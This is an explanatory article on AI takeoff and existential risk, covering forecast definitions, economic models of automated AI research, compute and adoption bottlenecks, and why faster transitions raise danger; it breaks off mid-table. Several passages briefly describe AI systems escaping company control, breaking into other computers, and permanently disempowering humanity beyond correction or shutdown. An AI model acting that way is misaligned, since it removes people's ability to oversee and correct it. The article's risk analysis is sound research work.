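# Existential risk from a rapid AI takeoff, and what it means for timeline forecasts

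## What do timeline forecasts and risk forecasts each predict?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Much of the concern is that AI systems could automate AI research and development (R&D) and so produce better AI systems themselves. If this happened fast enough, years of progress might take only months, leaving people little time to notice and correct mistakes. Forecasters who study this publish both timeline forecasts and risk forecasts. A timeline forecast gives a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated level of capability or effect. A risk forecast gives the probability that AI causes a stated harm.

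A timeline forecast predicts when advanced AI will arrive, while a risk forecast predicts how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Timeline forecasts often concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 may expect its arrival to go well or badly. If someone gives catastrophe a 10% chance without specifying a period, the figure could cover one decade or the whole of the future. Suppose one forecaster thinks AGI is 80% likely by 2030 and an AI catastrophe 1% likely this century, while another thinks AGI is 10% likely by 2030 and a catastrophe 40% likely this century. Both positions are coherent, so a forecaster's estimate of risk can't be worked out from their timeline alone.

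Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post from an AI safety organisation, is a published example of a pure timeline. It puts the chance of full AI R&D automation by the end of 2028 a bit below 30%, up from around 15%, and that number implies no particular probability of harm. People can also agree that a development is dangerous while disagreeing about when it will come. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 AI researchers, of whom 20 placed the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. The same group disagreed on basic questions of timing. (The interviewers had invited 182 people, so the 25 who accepted may not be typical of the field.)

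### Four separate events

Part of the confusion comes from treating four events as one, even though each can happen without the next: AI systems automate AI research, AI becomes far more capable than people, the economy and society change radically, and a catastrophe occurs.

If AI systems took over nearly all the research at one company in 2029, the first few generations of machine-designed systems might improve quickly. Each gain might then take more effort than the last, leaving the company with systems only somewhat better than its best staff. The "recursive self-improvement" that the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) models in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* includes cases like this, where the gains quickly fizzle out.

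If the gains continue and the company has AI far beyond any human expert by 2031, the world outside might still look much the same. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that even generally superhuman AI may not speed up technology very much, because scientific experiments take time, new materials need supply chains, and regulators need to approve things. If those delays are overcome, factories, laboratories and most jobs could change within a decade. That transformation would still not be a catastrophe if the systems did what people wanted and governments kept up.

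A catastrophe could also happen before any company has automated even part of its research. For example, terrorists might use an AI system specialized in biology to cause a pandemic in 2028.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, thinks much of the current disagreement over risk comes from different expectations about how long capable AI will take to change the world. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, an essay in Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter she edits, she suspects that many people with little fear of extinction expect AGI very soon but expect AI to take a very long time to transform the physical world. She offers no survey evidence, but this would explain how two people can both expect AGI in five years and want opposite policies.

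People also disagree about what counts as AGI. OpenAI's definition, which Planned Obsolescence quoted in January 2026, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." The commentator Dean Ball had recently claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI or at least met that definition, and Cotra was among those who disagreed. In *The term AGI is almost useless*, Helen Toner says she would rather people name the milestone they have in mind, such as fully automated AI R&D or "self-sufficient AI", which would no longer need humans for energy or chips and could therefore dispense with them. Self-sufficient AI is a far more demanding milestone than fully automated AI R&D, so a forecast date for one is a poor guide to the date for the other.

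Transformative AI is a different kind of milestone because it is defined by its effects, as AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A forecaster can predict AGI in 2030 and transformative AI in 2050 without contradiction.

### Takeoff and its speed

Takeoff is the period between AI that can do most AI research and AI far beyond human ability. Its speed is separate from its starting date. A takeoff could begin in 2060 and last three months, or begin in 2028 and last thirty years.

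The argument that an AI takeoff might be short goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He added that the first such machine is the last invention people need make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (passage reprinted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*).

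Ord spells out Good's implicit assumption that the process repeats, with a first AI creating a second, the second creating a third, and so on. The conclusion depends on how large each improvement is and how long it takes, which Good's premises don't settle. If each system designs a better successor but the improvements halve each time, from 50% to 25% to 12.5%, every machine beats the one before it, as Good's argument requires, yet capability never reaches two and a half times its starting level. If the improvements instead grew, or arrived at ever shorter intervals, capability would grow explosively. Good's argument is a reason to take this process seriously, but whether it leads to an explosion is an empirical question about the returns to AI research.

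Later writers also define "intelligence explosion" somewhat differently. Chan and colleagues mean a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. This definition is more useful because it specifies a rate. Field and colleagues read their interviewees a definition based on exponential growth in capabilities that, past a certain point, sustains itself without human intervention. A company whose human managers still approved every step could meet the first definition but not the second, while a fully automated process that grew at a modest exponential rate would meet only the second.

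The meanings of "fast" and "slow" takeoff have changed over time, so two people who say "slow" may mean lengths of time that differ by decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known scale in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). As Daniel Kokotajlo summarises it for the research group AI Impacts, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Cotra later used the terms differently in Planned Obsolescence. Her "fast takeoff" produces vastly superhuman AI within months of full automation, and her "slow takeoff" leads from automated science to an unrecognisable world within years. Both would be moderate on Bostrom's scale.

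Forecasts can also differ in what they count as AGI, which causes a similar problem. Cotra observes that people with the very shortest timelines tend to be forecasting a milder version of AGI. A milder AGI is further from superintelligence (AI far smarter than humans in most or all ways), so a lenient definition can produce both an early AGI date and a long takeoff.

In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a measurable way to distinguish slow takeoffs from fast ones. A takeoff is slow if world output, the total value of what the world economy produces, doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Suppose annual growth is 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% in successive years and then reaches 100%. Output multiplies by about 2.4 over the first four years, so the four-year doubling comes first and the takeoff is slow. If growth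 stayed at 3% until the year it reached 100%, the takeoff would be fast. Even a slow takeoff would be extraordinary, since doubling in four years requires growth averaging about 19% a year.

Kokotajlo applied the same test to estimates of world output that reach back to prehistory. He looked for any period in which output doubled in some number of years without having doubled earlier in four times that many years, and found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4,000 BC and 3,000 BC, having never before doubled within 4,000 years, and it probably did something similar between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC, around the start of farming. No later period qualifies, so the industrial revolution was a slow takeoff by this standard, and a fast one would have no precedent in recorded economic history. However, the early figures are sparse guesses, and two cases are weak evidence for a rule about a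 technology with no close parallel.

Output is also a weak measure of takeoff because it can lag behind the events that matter. AI systems could slip out of human control inside a few companies while growth figures looked ordinary. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson, who models AI takeoff, distinguishes a capabilities takeoff, which concerns how quickly AI's abilities improve around the time of AGI, from an impact takeoff, which concerns how quickly its effects on the world grow. Christiano's test and Cotra's preferred measure both track impact. Cotra's measure is how many years of progress at the old human pace, in fields such as batteries, robotics and spacecraft, fit into one calendar year once AI has automated the thinking. She suspects that most people sceptical of existential risk would put that number only modestly above one, if at all, and would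 say there is no takeoff.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers both the early extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and a drastic, lasting loss of its potential to develop in desirable ways. Ord's shorter definition, in *The Precipice* (2020), is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest case, but a permanent tyranny or a collapse from which civilisation never recovered would also qualify.

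The surveys that forecasters usually cite define a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which at today's population is more than 800 million people. Global and existential catastrophes overlap, but they are not the same. A pandemic that killed 15% of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt.

Permanent disempowerment without mass death is the hard case for risk forecasts. Suppose AI systems come to run the companies, armies and governments that matter, and people can no longer correct, restrain or shut them down. Nobody dies as a result, and most people live comfortably, perhaps better than now, but no human decision will ever again change the direction of events. A survey that counts only deaths would leave this outcome out. Chan and colleagues group the "marginalization or extinction of humanity"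 as the extreme outcomes of losing control, which suggests that they see both as catastrophic.

People who agree on every fact in that story may still classify it differently, for at least two reasons. One is what they value. If a good future consists of people living well, the comfortable version has lost little, and if it consists of people governing themselves, nearly everything has gone. The other is whose potential is at stake. An AI civilisation that flourished after sidelining its makers might count as intelligent life that began on Earth, in which case Bostrom's wording leaves room to say that the potential survived. Ord's wording makes that harder, unless one regards the machines as humanity's heirs. (Permanence adds a dispute of fact, since nobody could observe "never again" from inside the first century of it.)

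The definition of existential catastrophe can change a forecast substantially. Two people might both assign a 5% chance to extinction and a 20% chance to comfortable disempowerment. If one counts only extinction as existential catastrophe and the other counts both outcomes, they will report risks of 5% and 25%.

### Conditional probability

Many of the forecasts about rapid AI progress are conditional, which means that they give the probability of one thing if another happens. Take a commuter whose town has snow on 10% of winter mornings. When it snows, she is late for work 60% of the time, and otherwise 5% of the time. Her conditional probability of being late, given snow, is 60%. To find her overall probability of being late, she weights each case by how often it occurs:

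0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.105

So she is late on about one winter morning in ten, even though she is more likely than not to be late when it snows. The 60% figure, which applies only to snowy mornings, is nearly six times her overall chance of being late. The reverse conditional probability, that it has snowed given that she is late, is about 57% (0.06 divided by 0.105).

A conditional probability doesn't show whether the condition causes the outcome. If a commuter sees gritting lorries on the road, she should raise her estimate of being late, because lorries tend to come out when snow is on the way. But sending the lorries out on a dry morning would not make her late.

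A forecaster who gives rapid takeoff a 20% chance, and catastrophe a 30% chance if it happens, implies a 6% chance of catastrophe from rapid takeoff. The total risk also includes the danger from slower takeoffs. Davidson's older estimates in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* are also conditional. He assumed that AGI arrives by 2100 and estimated how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks in the world economy to AI that could readily automate all of them. He gave about a 10% chance that this would take less than three months, 25% less than a year, 50% less than three years and 80% less than ten years. Someone who thought AGI by 2100 was only 60% likely would have to multiply the 25% by 0.6, which gives a 15% chance that AGI arrives by 2100 and takeoff lasts less than a year.

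Davidson described his probabilities as still in flux, and they were especially sensitive to his assumption about how much computation training AGI would require. His median estimate was about 10³⁶ arithmetic operations with 2020 algorithms. Lowering that median to about 10³¹ raised his probability of a takeoff shorter than a year from about 25% to about 40%. A smaller training requirement would also bring AGI sooner, so the date of AGI and the speed of takeoff are separate quantities but may not be independent.

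## Could automating AI research cause a rapid takeoff?

Whether Good's chain of machines speeds up or peters out depends on how fast the AI research workforce grows compared with the difficulty of finding improvements. A rapid takeoff requires the workforce to grow faster. Economists have long studied this relationship in other fields of research, and most analyses of AI takeoff use their equations.

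### The feedback loop

The loop starts when an AI company uses its own AI systems as researchers to find ways to make the next systems more capable or cheaper to run. The company then puts the new systems to work on research, so it gets more or better research labour from the same computer chips. Most of the debate concerns software, because a company can use an improved model almost at once, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

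Leading AI companies now employ thousands of human researchers, and AI could add the equivalent of millions more. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10¹³ tokens (words or parts of words) a day. Models working on AI research tasks for up to eight hours have used about 500,000 tokens each. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million after allowing for error in the token count. This assumes that expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's models, and that OpenAI would use all its capacity for research.

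To work out what such a workforce would do to progress, Chan and colleagues start with an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is the rate at which it improves, and E is the amount of effective research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if λ is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.

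Once AI does all the research, E depends on A. If a software improvement halves the computing power that an AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so E = kA, where k is a constant. Substituting this into the equation, and writing c for k^λ, gives

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate:

(1/A) × dA/dt = c × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the right-hand side rises as A rises, so each improvement makes the next one come faster. If λ is smaller than β, growth slows down as the software gets better. Researchers call the ratio r = λ/β the returns to research effort, so growth accelerates when r > 1. When r is 2, doubling the research input quadruples software quality, and when r is 1, it only doubles software quality.

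Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly how long software progress now takes to halve the computation needed to train a model of a given ability. Since λ − β is 0.39, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress is ten times faster, and a year's worth of progress at the old pace would take about five weeks.

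If instead λ = 0.8 and β = 1.0, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last. The table gives the time in months for each case, with steady growth for comparison.

| | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | λ = β | λ = 0.8, β = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second doubling | 3.4 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Third doubling | 2.6 | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| Ninth doubling | 0.5 | 4.5 | 13.6 |
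| All nine together | 17 | 41 | 75 |

The accelerating case can't hold for long. Its doubling times shrink so fast that they add up to only 19 months, at which point the equation gives infinitely good software. The tenfold speed-up comes just two months before that. The example also has a λ above 1, so doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace. Ord and others restrict λ to 1 or less because researchers get in each other's way. Setting λ to 1 and keeping r the same would delay the tenfold speed-up only to about 23 months.

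Both examples begin at today's pace, but a sudden jump in research capacity could make progress fast even in the fading case. Suppose that automation immediately multiplied the research workforce by ten. With λ = 0.8, progress would start about six times faster (10^0.8 ≈ 6.3), and all nine doublings would take about a year, although each would still take longer than the last. More than three years of progress would then happen in one. If r is below 1, the loop can't keep accelerating by itself, but a big enough initial jump could still produce a fast takeoff that later slowed.

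### Estimates of r

The numbers in the worked example come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), a post for the research group Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research labour in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models, and compared it with estimates of how fast the software in each field had improved. Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. For language models, the 90% credible interval, the range that should contain the true value with 90% probability, is 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values below 1. Chan and colleagues averaged the central estimates of λ and β across the three fields, so their figure of 17 months is based on central values from very wide ranges.

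Counting papers is a crude way to measure research effort. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, relies on "residual connections" inspired by computer vision research, which a count of language papers leaves out. Ho and Whitfill tried a second method, based on growth at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. On a logarithmic scale where 1.1 means tripling every year, training efficiency grew by about 1.1 a year, computing power by 1.3 and staff by 0.85. They gave computing power about two-thirds of the weight in research, so total research input grew by about 1.15 a year. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold of 1, whereas the first estimate was above it.

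Both methods use data from years when AI companies were rapidly buying more chips. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may have depended on that growth. The transformer, for instance, improves large training runs much more than small ones, so its value partly reflects the money that companies later spent on scale. If the supply of chips stopped growing, r would probably be lower than the historical estimates.

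Other omissions point the opposite way. Most estimates ignore improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as better ways for a model to use software tools. They also assume that progress only makes AI researchers more numerous, not more capable. A company might gain much more from one brilliant AI researcher than from a thousand mediocre ones. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinite copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably do little for the world.

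Even the basic rate of software progress is uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how much the computation needed for a given ability falls each year. For the initial training stage alone, estimates at the largest scale include 2.5-fold and 3-fold, and one recent estimate for the whole process is 10-fold. If research input triples each year, as the paper assumes, a 2.5-fold improvement implies returns (r) of about 0.8, and a 10-fold improvement implies about 2.1. The paper's own calculation uses 3-fold, which gives returns of exactly 1. The available data don't settle whether r is above or below the threshold.

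### Limits on computing power

The simple equation leaves out the computing power ("compute") that researchers need for experiments. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only 10% of its R&D compute in 2024 for final training runs. It used the rest for experiments and other training that did not directly contribute to a released model. If 20 million AI researchers had to share today's chips, many might spend their time waiting for results.

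Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour can replace compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The outcome depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If they do, the data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion. More efficient algorithms wouldn't remove this bottleneck on their own, because they would reduce the compute needed for experiments and for frontier training by the same proportion. If researchers can learn enough from small experiments, an explosion remains possible. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small runs, but nobody knows how far this extends. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

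Ho and Whitfill consider an intermediate case. They assume that a 1% increase in compute raises research output by about two-thirds of a per cent, and that a 1% increase in labour raises it by one-third of a per cent. The number of AI researchers could then grow without limit, but each doubling would achieve only a third as much as doubling both labour and compute. This divides r by three and puts all their central estimates below 1. Only the top of the language-model interval would remain above 1, at about 1.07.

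Labour and compute might be even harder to substitute for each other, in which case compute would set a hard ceiling on the speed of research. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* describes a case where an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30 times. (This uses a standard economic formula with ρ = −0.2. If labour and compute count equally, the ceiling is 2^(1/0.2), or 32.) But a 30-fold speed-up would fit ten years of progress into four months, at least until improvements became too hard to find. A compute limit prevents a rapid takeoff only if the ceiling is low or the company reaches it late.

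### Tasks that AI can't do

Full automation is also a strong assumption. Suppose a research project takes 90 hours of coding and 10 hours of deciding what to try. Even if AI did the coding instantly, the project would still take 10 hours, so research would go only ten times faster. Any further speedup would require automating part of those 10 hours.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, builds a model to address this problem. He objects that the standard equation treats researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In his model, AI progress separately raises capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of work each chip does on tasks AI can already do.

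The two jobs limit each other. If AI can do a share α (alpha) of the tasks, then even unlimited AI labour can't speed up research by more than a factor of

(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where σ (sigma) measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. With Tadepalli's value of σ = 0.61, automating half of the tasks allows a speed-up of at most about six times, while automating 90% allows about 370 times. The limit is higher than in the coding example because tasks can partly stand in for each other and people can move to the ones that AI can't do. Reaching it would take an enormous amount of AI labour, though, and new capabilities alone don't supply any. They spread the same chips over more tasks.

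In this model, acceleration therefore sustains itself only if the returns on efficiency and the returns on capability both exceed 1. From recent trends, Tadepalli estimates the returns on efficiency at 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and the returns on capability at 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22). An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations, which drew each uncertain quantity from its plausible range. It occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

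The 49% isn't an overall probability of a rapid takeoff. Tadepalli's model covers the compute that runs AI researchers but leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and for training, either of which could stop an explosion that the model allows. It also holds the number of chips fixed, although companies would probably buy more if research started to accelerate. The more useful result is that progress can accelerate before AI automates every task, provided AI keeps taking over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

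### Time to train a new model

A large training run can take three months or more, and a company can't shorten it simply by adding researchers. In the accelerating example above, the ninth doubling of software quality takes about two weeks. To keep up that pace with three-month training runs, each new model would have to be several doublings better than its predecessor, or the company would have to keep improving a model it had already trained. Developers already improve finished models with further training and better tools, but it is unclear how much they could gain without training a new model.

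Ord studies this delay more generally and calls the time for one trip round the feedback loop the "generation time". Equations like the one above can reach infinity on a definite date because they assume that every tiny improvement feeds back into research immediately. If each trip round the loop takes at least a month, a company can complete at most twelve trips in a year. As long as each trip produces a finite improvement, the total after a year is finite too. (Ord writes r for the exponent 1+λ−β, whereas here r always means λ/β.)

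The explosion can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. Ord illustrates this with a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which digital researchers speed themselves up by developing faster computers. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, so the whole infinite series takes four years. If the times shrank more slowly, as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum would grow without limit and the explosion would never reach infinity, even if each improvement were far bigger than the last.

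Ord doubts that generation times can get close to zero. A model might rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but those tools are only a small part of what makes AI better, and he expects the gains to run out quickly if nothing else improves, while better initial training takes months. He thinks it plausible that growth would speed up as AI took over from people, settle at a fast exponential rate set by the shortest practical loop, and eventually level off.

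This is a good objection to predictions of infinite intelligence, but hardly anyone in the field makes them, and it is a weaker objection to a rapid takeoff. A minimum generation time limits how fast the loop can go, but that limit could be far above today's pace. Ord himself points out that if AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, a decade of progress would happen every year.

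### How far automation has got

AI already does a large share of the routine work at AI companies. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025. On an Anthropic index, the share of the company's R&D that its Claude models complete with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. However, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the index doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

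OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities, so even by OpenAI's account it falls well short of the fully automated loop in the equations.

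Independent evidence suggests that AI's research judgement is behind its engineering. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. These are only two cases. An earlier automated system also produced a paper that passed peer review, though at a conference workshop, where standards can be laxer. Chan and colleagues also note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

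Reports of how much faster people work with AI vary a lot. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of technical workers by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which respondents put their gains at 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's document on its Claude Mythos Preview model puts the figure at about four times. The amount of code that Anthropic's engineers merge each day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, because a company can still have to wait for the same experiments to finish.

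Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate whether the feedback is strong enough yet to sustain itself. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms raises the score by about 4.5 points. If the returns to research are 1, progress can continue at the same pace without more people or chips only if those 4.5 points double the productivity of AI research, which requires each point to add about 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has added about 9% since the launch of coding agents, which can write and test software on their own. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises research productivity by only about 50%.

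AI is therefore speeding up AI research, but on this estimate the speed-up would fade if companies stopped adding people and chips. The 9% is based on gains reported by engineers and is as uncertain as those reports, and it appears to be rising. The 15% threshold applies if returns to research are 1, and on the higher estimates of those returns it could already be below 9%. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

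Crossing the threshold for a while wouldn't guarantee an explosion either. AI may be much better at some parts of its own development than at others, in which case progress would come in spurts. For example, if the software that runs calculations on a chip uses only half of the chip's capacity, AI could double the speed of training by fixing that, but only once. On the other hand, measurements made today might understate the chance of an explosion. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* points out that experiments over the next year or two will probably use AI that still can't complete the whole research loop. Such AI would run into diminishing returns even if a later system that could complete the loop would not.

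### From better models to a changed world

AI could get much better at AI research without improving as much at other work. Developers can quickly test whether a new algorithm trains a model faster, so AI can learn from many attempts. A better way to run a hospital or raise a crop takes longer to test, and the results are noisier. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate the narrow abilities that feed back into AI research from the broad ones that raise economic output. Only the narrow abilities have to accelerate for the feedback loop to work. Cunningham and colleagues think the acceleration might also extend to mathematics and much of software, where answers are easy to check.

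The Interconnects newsletter essay *State of play of AI progress* argues that even software is unlikely to change very dramatically. It predicts that models will become reliable at many tasks they used to fail, but that the systems programmers work on will face largely the same constraints. The growth of AI-written code since then goes well beyond ordinary tool improvement, but it doesn't refute the claim about constraints, because code still has to fit existing systems and do something somebody wants.

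So far, the wider economy has changed little. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest case for expecting slow change. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building useful products with it and getting people to adopt them, and argue that different things limit the speed of each. Organisations have to change how they work, and where mistakes are dangerous, they have to learn gradually from real-world use. Narayanan and Kapoor cite electric power as one precedent. It took decades to raise factory productivity much because owners first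 had to redesign their factories around it. On this view, better models would arrive quickly, but the economic transformation would still take decades.

Suppose, for example, that a new drug needs three years of laboratory research and two years of clinical trials. If AI made the laboratory research instantaneous, the drug would still take two years, so development would be only two and a half times as fast. Running a hundred trials at once would give patients more drugs, but researchers would still have to wait two years to see how the patients in each trial fared.

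Others argue that capable AI would itself supply the labour to remove many of these limits. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy where progress in one field of research helps others. In a simplified example with two fields, a 1% improvement in software speeds up software progress by 0.7% and hardware progress by 0.4%, while a 1% improvement in hardware speeds up hardware progress by 0.7% and software progress by 0.4%. Neither field can sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.7 is below 1. But if both improve by 1%, progress in each speeds up by 1.1%, which is enough to sustain one. An estimate of r for software alone would leave out this effect between fields.

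Davidson and colleagues add an economic feedback loop, in which AI raises output and some of the extra output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of research in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate don't change this result if AI takes over the others fast enough. As with the software equation, infinite growth means the model must fail at some point, and the six-year figure depends on how quickly each field responds to the others. Still, the simulation is a reason not to assume that AI will move at the same speed as older technologies such as electric power, which couldn't be used to retrain the workforce or redesign the factories.

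The debate is therefore about how much of the adoption work AI can do. If AI remains a tool that people have to fit into their organisations, Narayanan and Kapoor's precedents are a good guide. The precedents are much weaker if companies can hire AI workers that run businesses and supervise experiments, or robots that build more factories. Even then, the physical feedback loops would be slower than the software one. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that loops beyond algorithms might take five to 20 years, compared with a few months for algorithms. The evidence best supports a possible burst of software progress over months or a few years, followed by economic change over a longer period.

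Even if AI takes a long time to transform the economy, some dangers could come sooner. AI systems could escape a company's control or break into other computers while most businesses still used AI only for paperwork. A small group with secret access to a much more capable model might use it to seize power. A virus designed with AI's help would spread by itself, whereas people would have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

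## Why would a faster transition be more dangerous?

Some of the danger from advanced AI comes from what it can do, regardless of how quickly it arrives. A model that can help design a pandemic virus is dangerous whether its developers took two years or twenty to build it. Speed adds danger only if reaching the same AI quickly is riskier than reaching it slowly. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the takeoff lasts twenty years and 25% if it lasts two. The faster takeoff then adds 15 percentage points of risk, and the other 10 would remain in a slow takeoff.

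People who doubt that a takeoff could be fast have less reason to worry about those 15 points. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a "persistent bottleneck" position, in which superintelligence might arrive a decade or more after AI that can fully automate AI R&D. If so, speed would add less danger, although the resulting superintelligence would be just as capable.

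### When some things speed up and others don't

A faster transition would be more dangerous because people wouldn't think, talk or learn faster to keep up with technology. If everything sped up equally, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the same events would just happen sooner. They compare a tenfold speedup in technology to technology advancing at its usual pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They also imagine squeezing the technological and political changes of 1925 to 2025 into a single decade. The Cuban Missile Crisis would then last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if the participants had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a much riskier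 course.

Speed is therefore harmful when it accelerates the processes that create risk more than those that reduce it. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), published by the nonprofit research group Forethought, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt make the related point that the order of inventions matters. A system that stops criminals from ordering the ingredients of a dangerous virus is far more useful if it is running before AI can design such a virus. Ord applies the argument about speed to automated AI research, which he expects to speed up AI capabilities more than safety research, deliberation inside AI companies and society's ability to respond.

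Viruses and vaccines show how such an imbalance can arise. AI could speed up the design of both, as Chan and colleagues note, but only the vaccine then has to be made and delivered. Scientists can already write the code for an mRNA vaccine within hours of learning a pathogen's genetic sequence, according to War on the Rocks (2026). Yet the first COVID vaccines took 326 days, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations hopes to cut that to 100, as aghuff notes in the newsletter post *The Defender's Advantage*. If AI were advancing ten times faster than today, even 100 days would bring almost three years of progress at today's pace.

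Computer security is more balanced, because AI can find software flaws and write fixes at similar speeds. Chan and colleagues think defence might keep pace with attack, though organisations would still have to install the fixes.

### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI capabilities advance ten times faster than they do now, and that making the next generation of AI safe would take a year at today's pace. AI can speed up 80% of the safety work tenfold, so that part takes 0.08 years. The other 20%, such as waiting for the results of long trials, still takes 0.2 years. The safety work is then more than three times faster, taking 0.28 years in total, but it still falls behind because capabilities advance in that time by as much as they would in 2.8 years at today's pace.

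If AI could speed up 99% of the safety work, the figure would drop to about 1.1 years. In general, if capabilities advance s times faster and AI speeds up a share f of the safety work by the same factor, the capability progress during one year's worth of safety work is

s × (1 − f) + f

If progress were ten times faster, a six-month legal process that AI can't shorten would span five years of progress. Transformer's news article *When AI starts writing itself* cites interviews in which AI researchers thought automation might speed up progress by a factor of two to 20. The table covers that range, with results in years of progress at today's pace.

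| Capability speed-up | One year of safety work, 80% accelerated | One year of safety work, 99% accelerated | Six-month legal process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.2 | 1.01 | 1 |
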